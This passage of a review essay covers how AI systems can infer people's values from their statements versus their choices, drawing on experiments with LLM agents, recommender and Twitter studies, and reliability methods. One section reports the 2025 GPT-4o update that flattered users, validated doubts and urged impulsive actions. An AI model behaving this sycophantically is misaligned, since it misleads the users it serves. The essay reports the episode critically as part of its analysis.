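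Among people who showed no inconsistencies, the agents did not differ significantly. Each additional inconsistency reduced the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent people have more to explain. Someone who follows the theory only has to describe her attitude to risk, but someone who doesn't must also describe how she treats different probabilities.

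Participants could not reliably tell whether their choices or their instructions would represent them better. Choices were more accurate for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before the second round, the researchers had asked participants which one they wanted an agent to use. Among those for whom the two differed in accuracy, 56% had picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than half. If everyone in this group had picked choices, 62% would have been right. Some people may still have a modest ability to tell, since it could easily go undetected in a sample of about 195, and with 13 questions per person, a difference of one or two may be luck.

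### What the comparison leaves open

Ellis and Huang judged both agents by the participant's later choices, which favours choice data if those choices are biased. The woman with the snack accepts it 73% of the time when it is in front of her but only 27% of the time when she decides a day ahead. If she tells an agent never to buy it, and researchers score the agent against what she does in the moment, her instruction will be right 27% of the time, while an agent that always predicts she will accept will be right 73% of the time. If the researchers score both against what she decides a day ahead, the figures are reversed. The match rate can't show which standard is right.

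Ellis and Huang acknowledge this problem and suggest studying cases where present bias or a desire to look good makes people's statements differ from their choices. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases. Lotteries for small sums avoid some of the difficulty because few people have reason to be ashamed of how they choose between them. For the same reason, the results may not extend to questions about privacy, diet or how a chatbot should discuss religion.

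The experiment was also short, taking the average participant 27 minutes, so the choices that the agents learned from and the choices they predicted came from the same sitting. Participants made both sets of choices in the same format and probably in much the same mood. This is a good test of whether an agent can predict someone's further choices within a sitting, but it provides little evidence about whether their earlier choices or their instructions would predict them better six months later.

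### Self-reports are steadier over months

Studies of attitudes to risk do cover longer periods, and in them self-reports look better. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking in a day-long session. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, some were questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and the rest were tasks in which they made risky choices, mostly for real money. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

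*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 such measures from 579,114 people in long-running surveys. The researchers used a statistical model that separates random error from gradual change. They defined reliability as the share of the differences between people that is not random error, so gradual change alone should not lower it.

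| Type of measure | Example | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | How willing the person is to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency | How many cigarettes she smokes each day | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Choice task | Which of two lotteries she picks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Both studies found choice tasks less reliable than self-reports. Reliability also varied widely between topics, especially for reported frequency, where it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that correlations fell as the interval between measurements grew, and fell more for self-reports than for choice tasks. One explanation is that choice tasks are so noisy from the start that gradual change barely lowers their correlations.

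The more serious problem is that statements and choices barely agree. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-descriptions and choice tasks. Noise explains only part of this, since correcting for the measures' reliabilities (0.68 and 0.46) raises the correlation to only about 0.11. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or less between types of measure, and the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed.

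Frey and colleagues also found that the choice tasks barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the self-descriptions. Someone who takes big risks when pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst is therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to pick the riskier lottery. This is a problem for any system that learns from choices, because the attitude to risk it infers will depend on which choices it observes.

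Frey and colleagues found a general tendency to take risks that runs through many of the measures, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later. The tendency was derived from the self-descriptions and reported frequencies, and it explained little or none of the variation in the choice tasks. The correlation is high partly because combining many measures reduces noise, but combining several lottery tasks in the same way did not make them much more reliable.

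Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity to answer the objection that self-reports are steady because people repeat a fixed story about themselves, whether or not they act on it. In that research, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than the tasks did.

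The evidence for risk-taking itself is weaker. In Frey and colleagues' data, people's reports of risky activities correlated only weakly with their self-descriptions (0.13) and with choice tasks (0.03). The higher correlation with self-descriptions may partly reflect how people like to present themselves, since they supplied both. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that few studies have tested whether measures of risk preference predict real outcomes such as hospital visits or investments.

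These findings are compatible with the lottery experiment because the two concern different predictions. A person's choices in 13 lotteries predict their choices in the next 13 well, but may reveal little about how they drive or invest. A system that will make only one type of decision can reasonably learn from past decisions of that type. A general assistant has to apply what it learns in many settings, and the low correlations between tasks suggest that choices in one setting will often be poor predictors of choices in others.

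### Strong effects and poor measurements of individuals

Choice tasks are unreliable measures of individuals, even though some of the best-known results in psychology come from behavioural tasks. Experimenters want tasks that affect everyone similarly, which makes it hard to tell one person from another.

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) examined the reliability of seven popular tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word itself names a different colour. This effect appeared in every attempt in a large replication project. But when the same students took the test twice, three weeks apart, the size of each student's effect had a reliability of only 0.60 in one study and 0.66 in another. In the flanker task, where people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, the figures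 were 0.40 and 0.57. The same students also completed an impulsivity questionnaire, whose scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

The measure of reliability they used is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

A task can therefore be unreliable either because its scores contain a lot of error or because people hardly differ on it. In the flanker study with a reliability of 0.40, the typical error in a student's score was only 15 milliseconds. If the sessions did not differ overall, these figures imply that the students' true scores had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds, less than the error. The students' plain reaction times on trials without conflicting arrows had a larger typical error, 24 milliseconds, but a reliability of 0.74, because some students are much faster than others.

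The easy lotteries show very clearly that people prefer better odds, but like the flanker task, they don't show how one person differs from another.

This matters for systems that correct present bias. Correcting a person's choices requires an estimate of how strong that person's bias is, and a task that demonstrates the bias in every group of participants may measure it badly in an individual. If the system uses the average instead, it will overcorrect some people and undercorrect others.

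Better tasks can reduce the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports that redesigned versions of the flanker and Stroop tasks gave reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials each. Low reliability in the existing tasks therefore doesn't prove that behaviour can't measure individuals. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) explains that noise also makes differences between groups look smaller, contrary to a common belief that unreliable measures are harmless when researchers only compare groups.

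### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have also tried to measure attitudes without relying on either statements or ordinary choices. The best-known method is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in which people use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. In one round, one key might stand for young faces and good words, and the other for old faces and bad words. In another round, the pairings switch. Someone who is faster when "young" shares a key with "good" gets a score that indicates a preference for the young.

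If the Implicit Association Test worked well for individuals, it could help with learning values that people can't or won't report, but its scores are not very stable. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.50 between people's scores on different occasions, across 58 studies. Internal consistency within a single session is much higher, averaging 0.80. Part of a person's score is therefore consistent within a session but doesn't carry over to another day.

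In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) used data from 2,036 people who took a test about race twice to look for the source of this instability. The part of the responses that reflects people's associations was unstable, while the part that reflects their efforts to answer accurately was more stable. They could not determine whether the associations themselves depend on context or are stable but measured noisily by the test.

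Questionnaire scores can be much more stable than scores on an Implicit Association Test (IAT). In *A multi-faceted approach to the study of the relationship* (2026), participants twice completed a standard self-esteem questionnaire and an IAT designed to measure self-esteem. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.86 for the questionnaire and 0.30 for the IAT.

Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take the test, used to tell visitors that a score of 0.35 on its race test showed a "moderate" preference. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) estimate a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.68 around such a score, which covers everything from almost no preference to a strong one. The website has since changed its feedback. Greenwald and colleagues agree that a single test can't diagnose an individual's attitude, but they report that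 the average of eight tests over two years had a reliability of 0.89. The standard formula for averaging eight measurements, each with a reliability of 0.50, gives the same figure if the day-to-day variation is independent noise.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people to estimate how much the test and people's explicit answers each contributed to predicting how people treat members of other groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, the test contributed 0.14 and the explicit answers 0.11. A contribution of 0.14 corresponds to at most about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

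The results varied widely with the studies' methods. Studies with the most suitable methods, such as a standard version of the test and a measure of behaviour that closely matched it, gave an average correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.02 for those with the least suitable methods. The higher figure needs confirmation in new studies, because it comes from only 13 results and Kurdi and colleagues identified the combination of methods from data they already had. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) reports a lower average correlation of 0.079 between the test and 250 outcomes. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, conclude that the test adds a negligible amount to what self-reports already predict.

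Even if IAT scores correlated more strongly with behaviour, that would not show that they measure values. Someone may associate old age with bad things because she has seen many advertisements that do so, yet firmly reject that association. A system that treated her score as a value would act on an association she rejects. The IAT is therefore a weak basis for learning what an individual values, although researchers may still find it useful for studying groups.

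### Statements without consequences

Economists often distrust self-reports because people can say they would do something without having to do it. For this reason, researchers usually pay participants based on their choices in laboratory tasks. Frey and colleagues' results show that payment doesn't guarantee a better measure. Seven of their eight behavioural tasks paid money, but the unpaid questionnaires gave more stable results and agreed with one another more.

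Payment addresses a different problem, which economists call hypothetical bias. People tend to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real, and repeating the question won't reveal this error. Suppose Anna says she would pay $40 for a concert ticket and Ben says $20, but each would actually pay half that. They might give the same answers every time. A system that used those answers would correctly predict that Anna would pay more than Ben, but it would overestimate both amounts.

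The bias does more harm when its size differs between options. Suppose Anna also says that she would give $60 to a local park but would really give $15, because promising to be generous is easier than giving the money. Her statements would rank the park above the concert, even though she would spend more on the concert. A system could correct her statements if it knew how much she exaggerates in each case. It would also have to make the normative assumption that her spending is the right standard, which is open to doubt because she may regret giving so little to the park.

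Ellis and Huang reduced this problem by paying participants according to what the agents chose. Because this gave participants a reason to get their instructions right, the results may overstate how well ordinary, unpaid statements would predict choices.

### Asking questions in place of waiting for instructions

Participants in the lottery experiment also had to guess what an agent would need to know. They saw no sample prompts, got no reply, and couldn't revise their instructions after watching the agent make a mistake. A language model could instead interview the person, an approach called generative active task elicitation. If she writes that she prefers to avoid risk, the next question might be whether she would give up a guaranteed $15 for a 95% chance of $20. Her answer is a stated preference, but it's about a specific choice, so she doesn't have to work out a general rule.

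Ellis and Huang did not test interviews, but their finding that two well-chosen questions are as useful as a whole set of instructions gives some reason to expect interviews to help, as long as the model asks about cases where people differ. Interviews would still have the other weaknesses of stated preferences. The answers would be hypothetical unless the person expected the system to act on them, and the wording of the questions could shape the preferences the model was trying to discover. A fair test would give people equal time to answer questions, write instructions or make choices, and would compare the results after weeks as well as minutes.

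A system can use both kinds of evidence, but it then has to decide what to do when they disagree. In the lottery experiment, a participant's choices and instructions led Claude to different predictions on 25% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 on 28%. When Ellis and Huang gave the models both kinds of evidence without saying which should take priority, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference comes from how the two companies train their models, though they did not test this.

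## What should a system do when words and behaviour conflict?

Ellis and Huang found that language models differ in whether they follow a person's instructions or her past choices when these conflict, but that doesn't show which source deserves more weight. To decide, a designer needs to know why the two conflict. One common explanation is that people act on impulses they would reject on reflection.

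### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will take it away. An online platform has the same problem, because it can measure how much people watch but not whether they are glad they did.

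Their model divides a user into two selves. While she is still interested, her reflective self gets an average value of v from each video and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. Her impulsive self reacts faster. After each video, it has a probability p of carrying on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

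A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each of them gives her a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, the impulsive self keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of them costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

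If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app. Here are some examples with W = 1:

| Content | v | q | p | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to stop watching | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |
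| Padded out | 1.5 | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

In both the second and third rows, viewing rises from two videos to three, but the user is better off in one case and worse off in the other. A platform that looked only at the length of visits could not tell the two cases apart. If it kept increasing the moreishness of its content, viewing would rise to six videos and then drop to zero, because the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

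The last row shows that more use can mean less benefit even when the user isn't acting on impulse. She may need a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught her. Moreishness is not always bad, since a change that makes videos harder to stop watching may also make them more valuable. Maximising use works reasonably well if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

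### What a platform needs besides usage data

Surveys could help separate these cases. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted two videos and watched three, the extra video implies that p/(1 − p) = 1, so p is one half. The platform could also ask how satisfied they were and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the model, satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests that the content is valuable but also moreish.

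Some behaviour is also more informative than the length of a visit. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the content is probably becoming more moreish. Platforms can also experiment with their design. A reminder to take a break makes little difference to people who still want to watch, but it gives those who have had enough but keep watching on impulse a chance to leave. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

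Counting visits works only if people foresee how long they will stay, which is an assumption of the model. Someone who opens the app every evening for "just one video" and never learns that she will stay longer will keep coming back, and counting her visits will wrongly suggest that she is satisfied.

Kleinberg and colleagues also make an explicit normative assumption in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Without it, the same formulas would describe a disagreement between two selves, and there would be no reason to call the second phase a loss.

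### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for a conflict between words and behaviour on Twitter (now X). Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

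Compared with the most recent tweets, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 lower.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. Their evidence is good for political tweets, but over all tweets the ranking did slightly better than the simple alternative. The study also didn't measure what participants clicked on. The evidence that people's behaviour favours the ranking comes from Twitter's own experiments, in which the ranking increased time spent on the site. The study therefore doesn't show that the same person lingered on a tweet and then said she didn't want it.

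The researchers also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of the roughly twenty she had rated. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But the participants' stated preferences were partisan too. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on her own side, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common as before.

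A modified version broke ties between equally rated tweets by preferring those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if more were available.

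A newer audit suggests the type of behaviour matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, comparing each person's own ranking of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values a language model detected in posts. A person's own values correlated at 0.30 on average with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

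Epstein and colleagues then looked at which posts people had engaged with:

| Type of engagement | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People may reply to a post because they object to it. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that counts an objection as approval will show people more of what they object to, and they may then reply to that too. This explanation is plausible but untested, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Their engagement data come from only 149 people and 961 events. If 6.8% of those events were replies, as in the figure they report, there were only about 65 replies.

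If they are right, part of the conflict between words and behaviour comes from misreading the behaviour. A platform could fix that part by giving replies less weight, without asking users anything.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a system targets people's ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both kinds of preference from a person's interest in other articles.

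In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated their interest in 42 articles. Each then received a recommendation from a set of ten others, based on her predicted actual preferences, on her predicted ideal preferences, or on chance. Participants could accept the recommendation or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random. To make the groups comparable, everyone then read the recommended article, whatever she had chosen. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles:

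| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed articles like the scandal story more, but they felt better off after articles like the finance tips and said they were more likely to return to the service that recommended them. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' prediction that engaging content can drive people away.

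This is weaker evidence about words and behaviour than it seems, because the "actual" preferences were also statements. Someone who believes she ought to read about pensions may also believe that reading about them made her better off. The only behaviour in the table is whether people accepted the recommendation, and nobody had to pay for the service or come back to it.

The comparison also favoured the ideal recommendations. When the researchers checked their models on the training data, the recommendations based on ideals scored 15 points higher (out of 100) on people's ideal preferences than those based on actual preferences, but only 4 points lower on their actual preferences. The results might have been different if following people's ideals had meant recommending articles they found really dull.

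### The case for trusting behaviour

A person's ideal may describe who she would like to be, or who she would like others to see, which is one reason to distrust it. Khambatta and colleagues' training data contain a hint of this. Personalised recommendations scored 6.6 points higher on people's actual preferences than recommending the same popular article to everyone, but only 3.2 points higher on their ideal preferences. People may have similar ideas about what they ought to read, though the models may also have been worse at predicting ideals.

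People can also state preferences about things they know little about. Someone may say she dislikes opera without having heard one. If a friend takes her to one and she then buys a season ticket, the purchase is better evidence than her statement. Statements can also leave out costs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, note that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and still choose better-paid jobs over more fulfilling ones. Such a person may lack self-control, or she may have rent to pay and an elderly parent to support. A system that steered her towards a lower-paid job because of what she said in a survey could do her serious harm.

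Overriding what people do can therefore be paternalistic. A woman who comes home tired and reads about a paternity scandal may be getting what she wants from half an hour of reading. The problem is worse when the system has to guess her ideals. In Khambatta and colleagues' main experiment, participants never said what they ideally wanted to read. Models trained on data from other people predicted it instead. In tests on the training data, the article the models ranked first fell outside the person's own top three out of ten up to 45% of the time.

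Enforcing a limit is much less paternalistic when the person set it herself and can remove it. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting users request, for example, more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, even if they tend to click on the gossip.

Even so, behaviour is not the better source in general. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that economists infer how much people value longer lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. People who take those jobs are not typical, and the method assumes that they can weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. Behaviour is most convincing when someone has tried the options before and feels the benefits and drawbacks straight away. Statements deserve more weight when the drawbacks come later or when a product's design makes it hard to stop.

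### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Explicit ratings can also mislead developers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

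Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, and the results of its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release it changed the model's standing instructions, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

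A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so the episode doesn't fit a simple contrast between thoughtful words and thoughtless behaviour. Users give it in the moment, about a single answer, and may not know whether the answer is any good. If a chatbot tells a man that his business plan is brilliant, he may give the answer a thumbs-up and lose his savings a year later. A survey at the end of the conversation would have the same weakness, which is a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that platforms measure benefit by asking people how satisfied they were.

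OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually find out that the advice was bad, but it will not help when they never find out or blame the failure on something else. OpenAI's trial before the release tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, none of which show whether an answer served the person well. To learn that, a developer could randomly assign people to a more or a less agreeable model and compare their ratings at the time with how their decisions turned out.

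### Estimating values from both sources

A designer who has both statements and choices doesn't need to discard either. Joint estimation fits a single set of values to both sources with the Bradley-Terry model, but gives each source its own noise level, β:

log-odds of preferring A to B = β × (value of A − value of B)

A higher β means less noise.

Suppose a film service asks a woman many times which of two kinds of film she would rather watch, and also records what she watches when it offers her both:

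| Pair | Her answers | Log-odds | Her viewing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary over drama | 88% | 2.0 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Drama over comedy | 73% | 1.0 | 62% | 0.5 |

For both pairs, the log-odds in her answers are twice those in her viewing, so if β is 1 for her viewing, it must be 2 for her answers. A single set of values then fits both her answers and her viewing: 1.5 for documentaries, 0.5 for dramas and 0 for comedies. A model with the same noise level for both sources would average the first row to 81% and overestimate how often she picks the documentary.

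Joint estimation is most useful when one source has gaps. Suppose the service has no filmed operas, but the woman says she would pick a comedy over an opera 73% of the time. That is equivalent to log-odds of 1.0, which correspond to log-odds of 0.5 in her viewing, so the service can predict that she would watch the comedy about 62% of the time.

The method fails if the two sources measure different things. Suppose she says she would pick a documentary over a comedy 88% of the time, but when both are on offer she watches the comedy 73% of the time. A single set of values cannot rank the documentary higher to fit her answers and lower to fit her viewing. The model can at best fit one source perfectly and treat the other as coin tosses, with a β of zero.

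Which source the model treats as random then depends on how much data there is from each. Treating her answers as random lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.33 per answer, while treating her viewing as random lowers it by about 0.11 per film. With 100 answers and 200 films, the best fit is that she values documentaries more, but with 400 films it is that she values comedies more, although nothing about her has changed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms have orders of magnitude less survey data than behavioural data, so in practice the model would usually treat what people say as random.

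A modeller can detect the problem by fitting each source separately and checking whether the values match, apart from scale, but solving it is harder. If the modeller adds a term for self-presentation to the answers and a term for temptation to the viewing, the data can't separate these terms from the woman's values. With β at 1 for both sources, the woman may value documentaries 2 units more than comedies and feel a temptation of 3 towards comedies. Or she may value comedies 1 unit more and exaggerate her liking for documentaries by 3. Both explanations give log-odds for documentaries of 2 in her answers and −1 in her viewing. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption or other evidence, such as whether she regrets what she watched.

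### Treating all feedback as a choice

People also express what they want in ways other than survey answers and choices from a menu. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same approach to these other kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. To apply the usual formula for such choices, the system needs to know what the person could have done instead and what each option would mean for its own behaviour.

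| Feedback to a robot | What the person chose from | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two actions | The two actions | The chosen action is probably better |
| Demonstrating a task | Every way she could have done it | Her way is probably among the best |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping is probably better than what it was about to do |
| Giving an instruction | Other instructions she could have given | Actions that fit this instruction are probably better than those that fit the others |
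| Punishing the robot | Punishing or rewarding it | It probably did worse than she expected |

A system can avoid overly literal readings by considering what else the speaker could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But its owner could have told it to stand still if she had wanted that, so she probably wants it to reach its destination by a dry route.

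Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind and one shared reward function, as in the film example. The system can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for next by calculating which is expected to be most informative. In their experiments, demonstrations were best when the system knew little, and comparisons were better for later refinements.

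The method depends on getting the options right, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may be wrong about options it can't observe. Suppose a platform treats every autoplayed video as a choice to watch instead of leaving. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's impulsive self can keep watching before she has considered leaving. The platform would then count videos she didn't want as evidence that she wanted them.

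The assumption of one shared reward function also affects what the system asks. If the film service has inferred that the woman's answers are random, it will calculate that another answer would give it no information and stop asking her, even though asking why she watches comedies might be the best way to resolve the conflict.

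## How can a change of values be told from noise?

Joint estimation assumes that the woman's values stay the same while the film service collects its evidence. Suppose she rates her interest in documentaries at 80 out of 100 in January and at 50 in June. The service can't tell from these two ratings whether her interest fell or was 65 all along, with each rating off by 15.

Asking people twice can't separate change from noise, even with thousands of people. Suppose their January and June ratings correlate at 0.60. That correlation is the reliability of the ratings multiplied by the stability of the values behind them, which is the correlation between people's true values on the two occasions. The reliability could be 0.60 if nobody has changed, the stability could be 0.60 if the ratings contain no error, or the two could be 0.72 and 0.83. A researcher who reports a test-retest correlation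 as a measure of reliability has assumed that nobody changed.

### Heise's three-wave method

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third measurement can separate the two. Let ρ be the reliability, s12 the stability from the first wave to the second, and s23 the stability from the second to the third. The correlations between the three sets of ratings are then

r12 = ρ × s12

r23 = ρ × s23

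r13 = ρ × s12 × s23

Random error lowers each correlation by the same factor, however far apart the waves are, but change accumulates. Solving the equations gives

ρ = r12 × r23 / r13

s12 = r13 / r23 and s23 = r13 / r12

Here are two cases that look the same after two waves:

| Correlation between adjacent waves | Correlation between first and third waves | Reliability | Stability per interval |
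|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the first case, people's values are changing. In the second, they are not, and the ratings are simply noisier.

The method assumes that reliability is equal at every wave, which may not be true if something happens between waves. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera illustrates the method with 74 adults who took a knowledge test once before a course on family planning and twice after it. If such a course makes people's knowledge more alike, the test becomes less reliable even with the same amount of error. Valera also applies a version by Wiley and Wiley (1970), which assumes that the amount of error, rather than the reliability, is equal at every wave.

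The method also requires errors to be independent from one wave to the next. Suppose nobody's values change and the correlation between any two waves would be 0.60, but some people remember their last rating and repeat it, which raises the correlation between adjacent waves to 0.65. The formulas then give a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 0.92, which wrongly indicates that values drifted.

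The third assumption is that change depends only on a person's last state. Moods break this assumption. Suppose the ratings contain no error, but each person's interest in documentaries is a fixed level plus a mood that is new each month. All three correlations could be 0.60, and the method would give a reliability of 0.60 and no change, counting the moods as noise. That suits a service meant to learn lasting tastes, although the woman may really have wanted a comedy that evening.

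*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even minor violations of this assumption can greatly bias the estimated reliability. A fourth wave makes it possible to check the assumption. If adjacent waves correlate at 0.60 and waves two apart at 0.50, then under the assumption the first and fourth waves should correlate at about 0.42 (0.50 × 0.50 / 0.60). A clearly higher correlation would suggest that people tend to return to their old values.

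According to the same paper, the estimates can be very imprecise, especially when stability is low. With 100 people and the correlations in the first row of the table, the standard errors of the reliability and the stability are both about 0.11, so an estimated stability of 0.83 is compatible with no change. If the true stability were 0.50, the standard error of the reliability would rise to about 0.36.

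Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If a scandal raises every user's privacy rating by 10 points, the correlations will stay the same, so researchers have to look at the averages too. The method describes a group, so it can't identify which members have changed.

### Disagreement over longer intervals

A similar test works for choices. Suppose a woman picks A over B with probability 0.9 every time. Her answers on two occasions differ if she picks A then B, or B then A, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If her values don't change, this rate is the same whether the two occasions are an hour or a year apart.

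Now suppose she picks her current favourite 90% of the time, but has a 5% chance each week of switching favourites. Her answers then disagree more often as the interval between them grows. Disagreement can also rise without any drift if she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it. The last column assumes she does this 80% of the time within a session, 40% after a week, 10% after four weeks and never after twelve.

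| Interval | Noise only | Noise and drift | Noise and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 18% | 18% | 4% |
| One week | 18% | 21% | 11% |
| Four weeks | 18% | 29% | 16% |
| Twelve weeks | 18% | 41% | 18% |

An observer who stopped after four weeks could easily mistake the last column for drift. With more time, the observer could tell the two apart, because memory stops affecting the rate once she has forgotten her answers, while drift keeps pushing it towards 50%. Moods would make the rate rise between the same session and the next day and then stay flat.

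Researchers can make earlier answers harder to remember by shuffling the order of the options and hiding the repeated questions among new ones. Rewording the questions would hide them better, but different wording can change the answer. Waiting until people have forgotten their earlier answers avoids this problem, but researchers then lose the short intervals they use to measure noise.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

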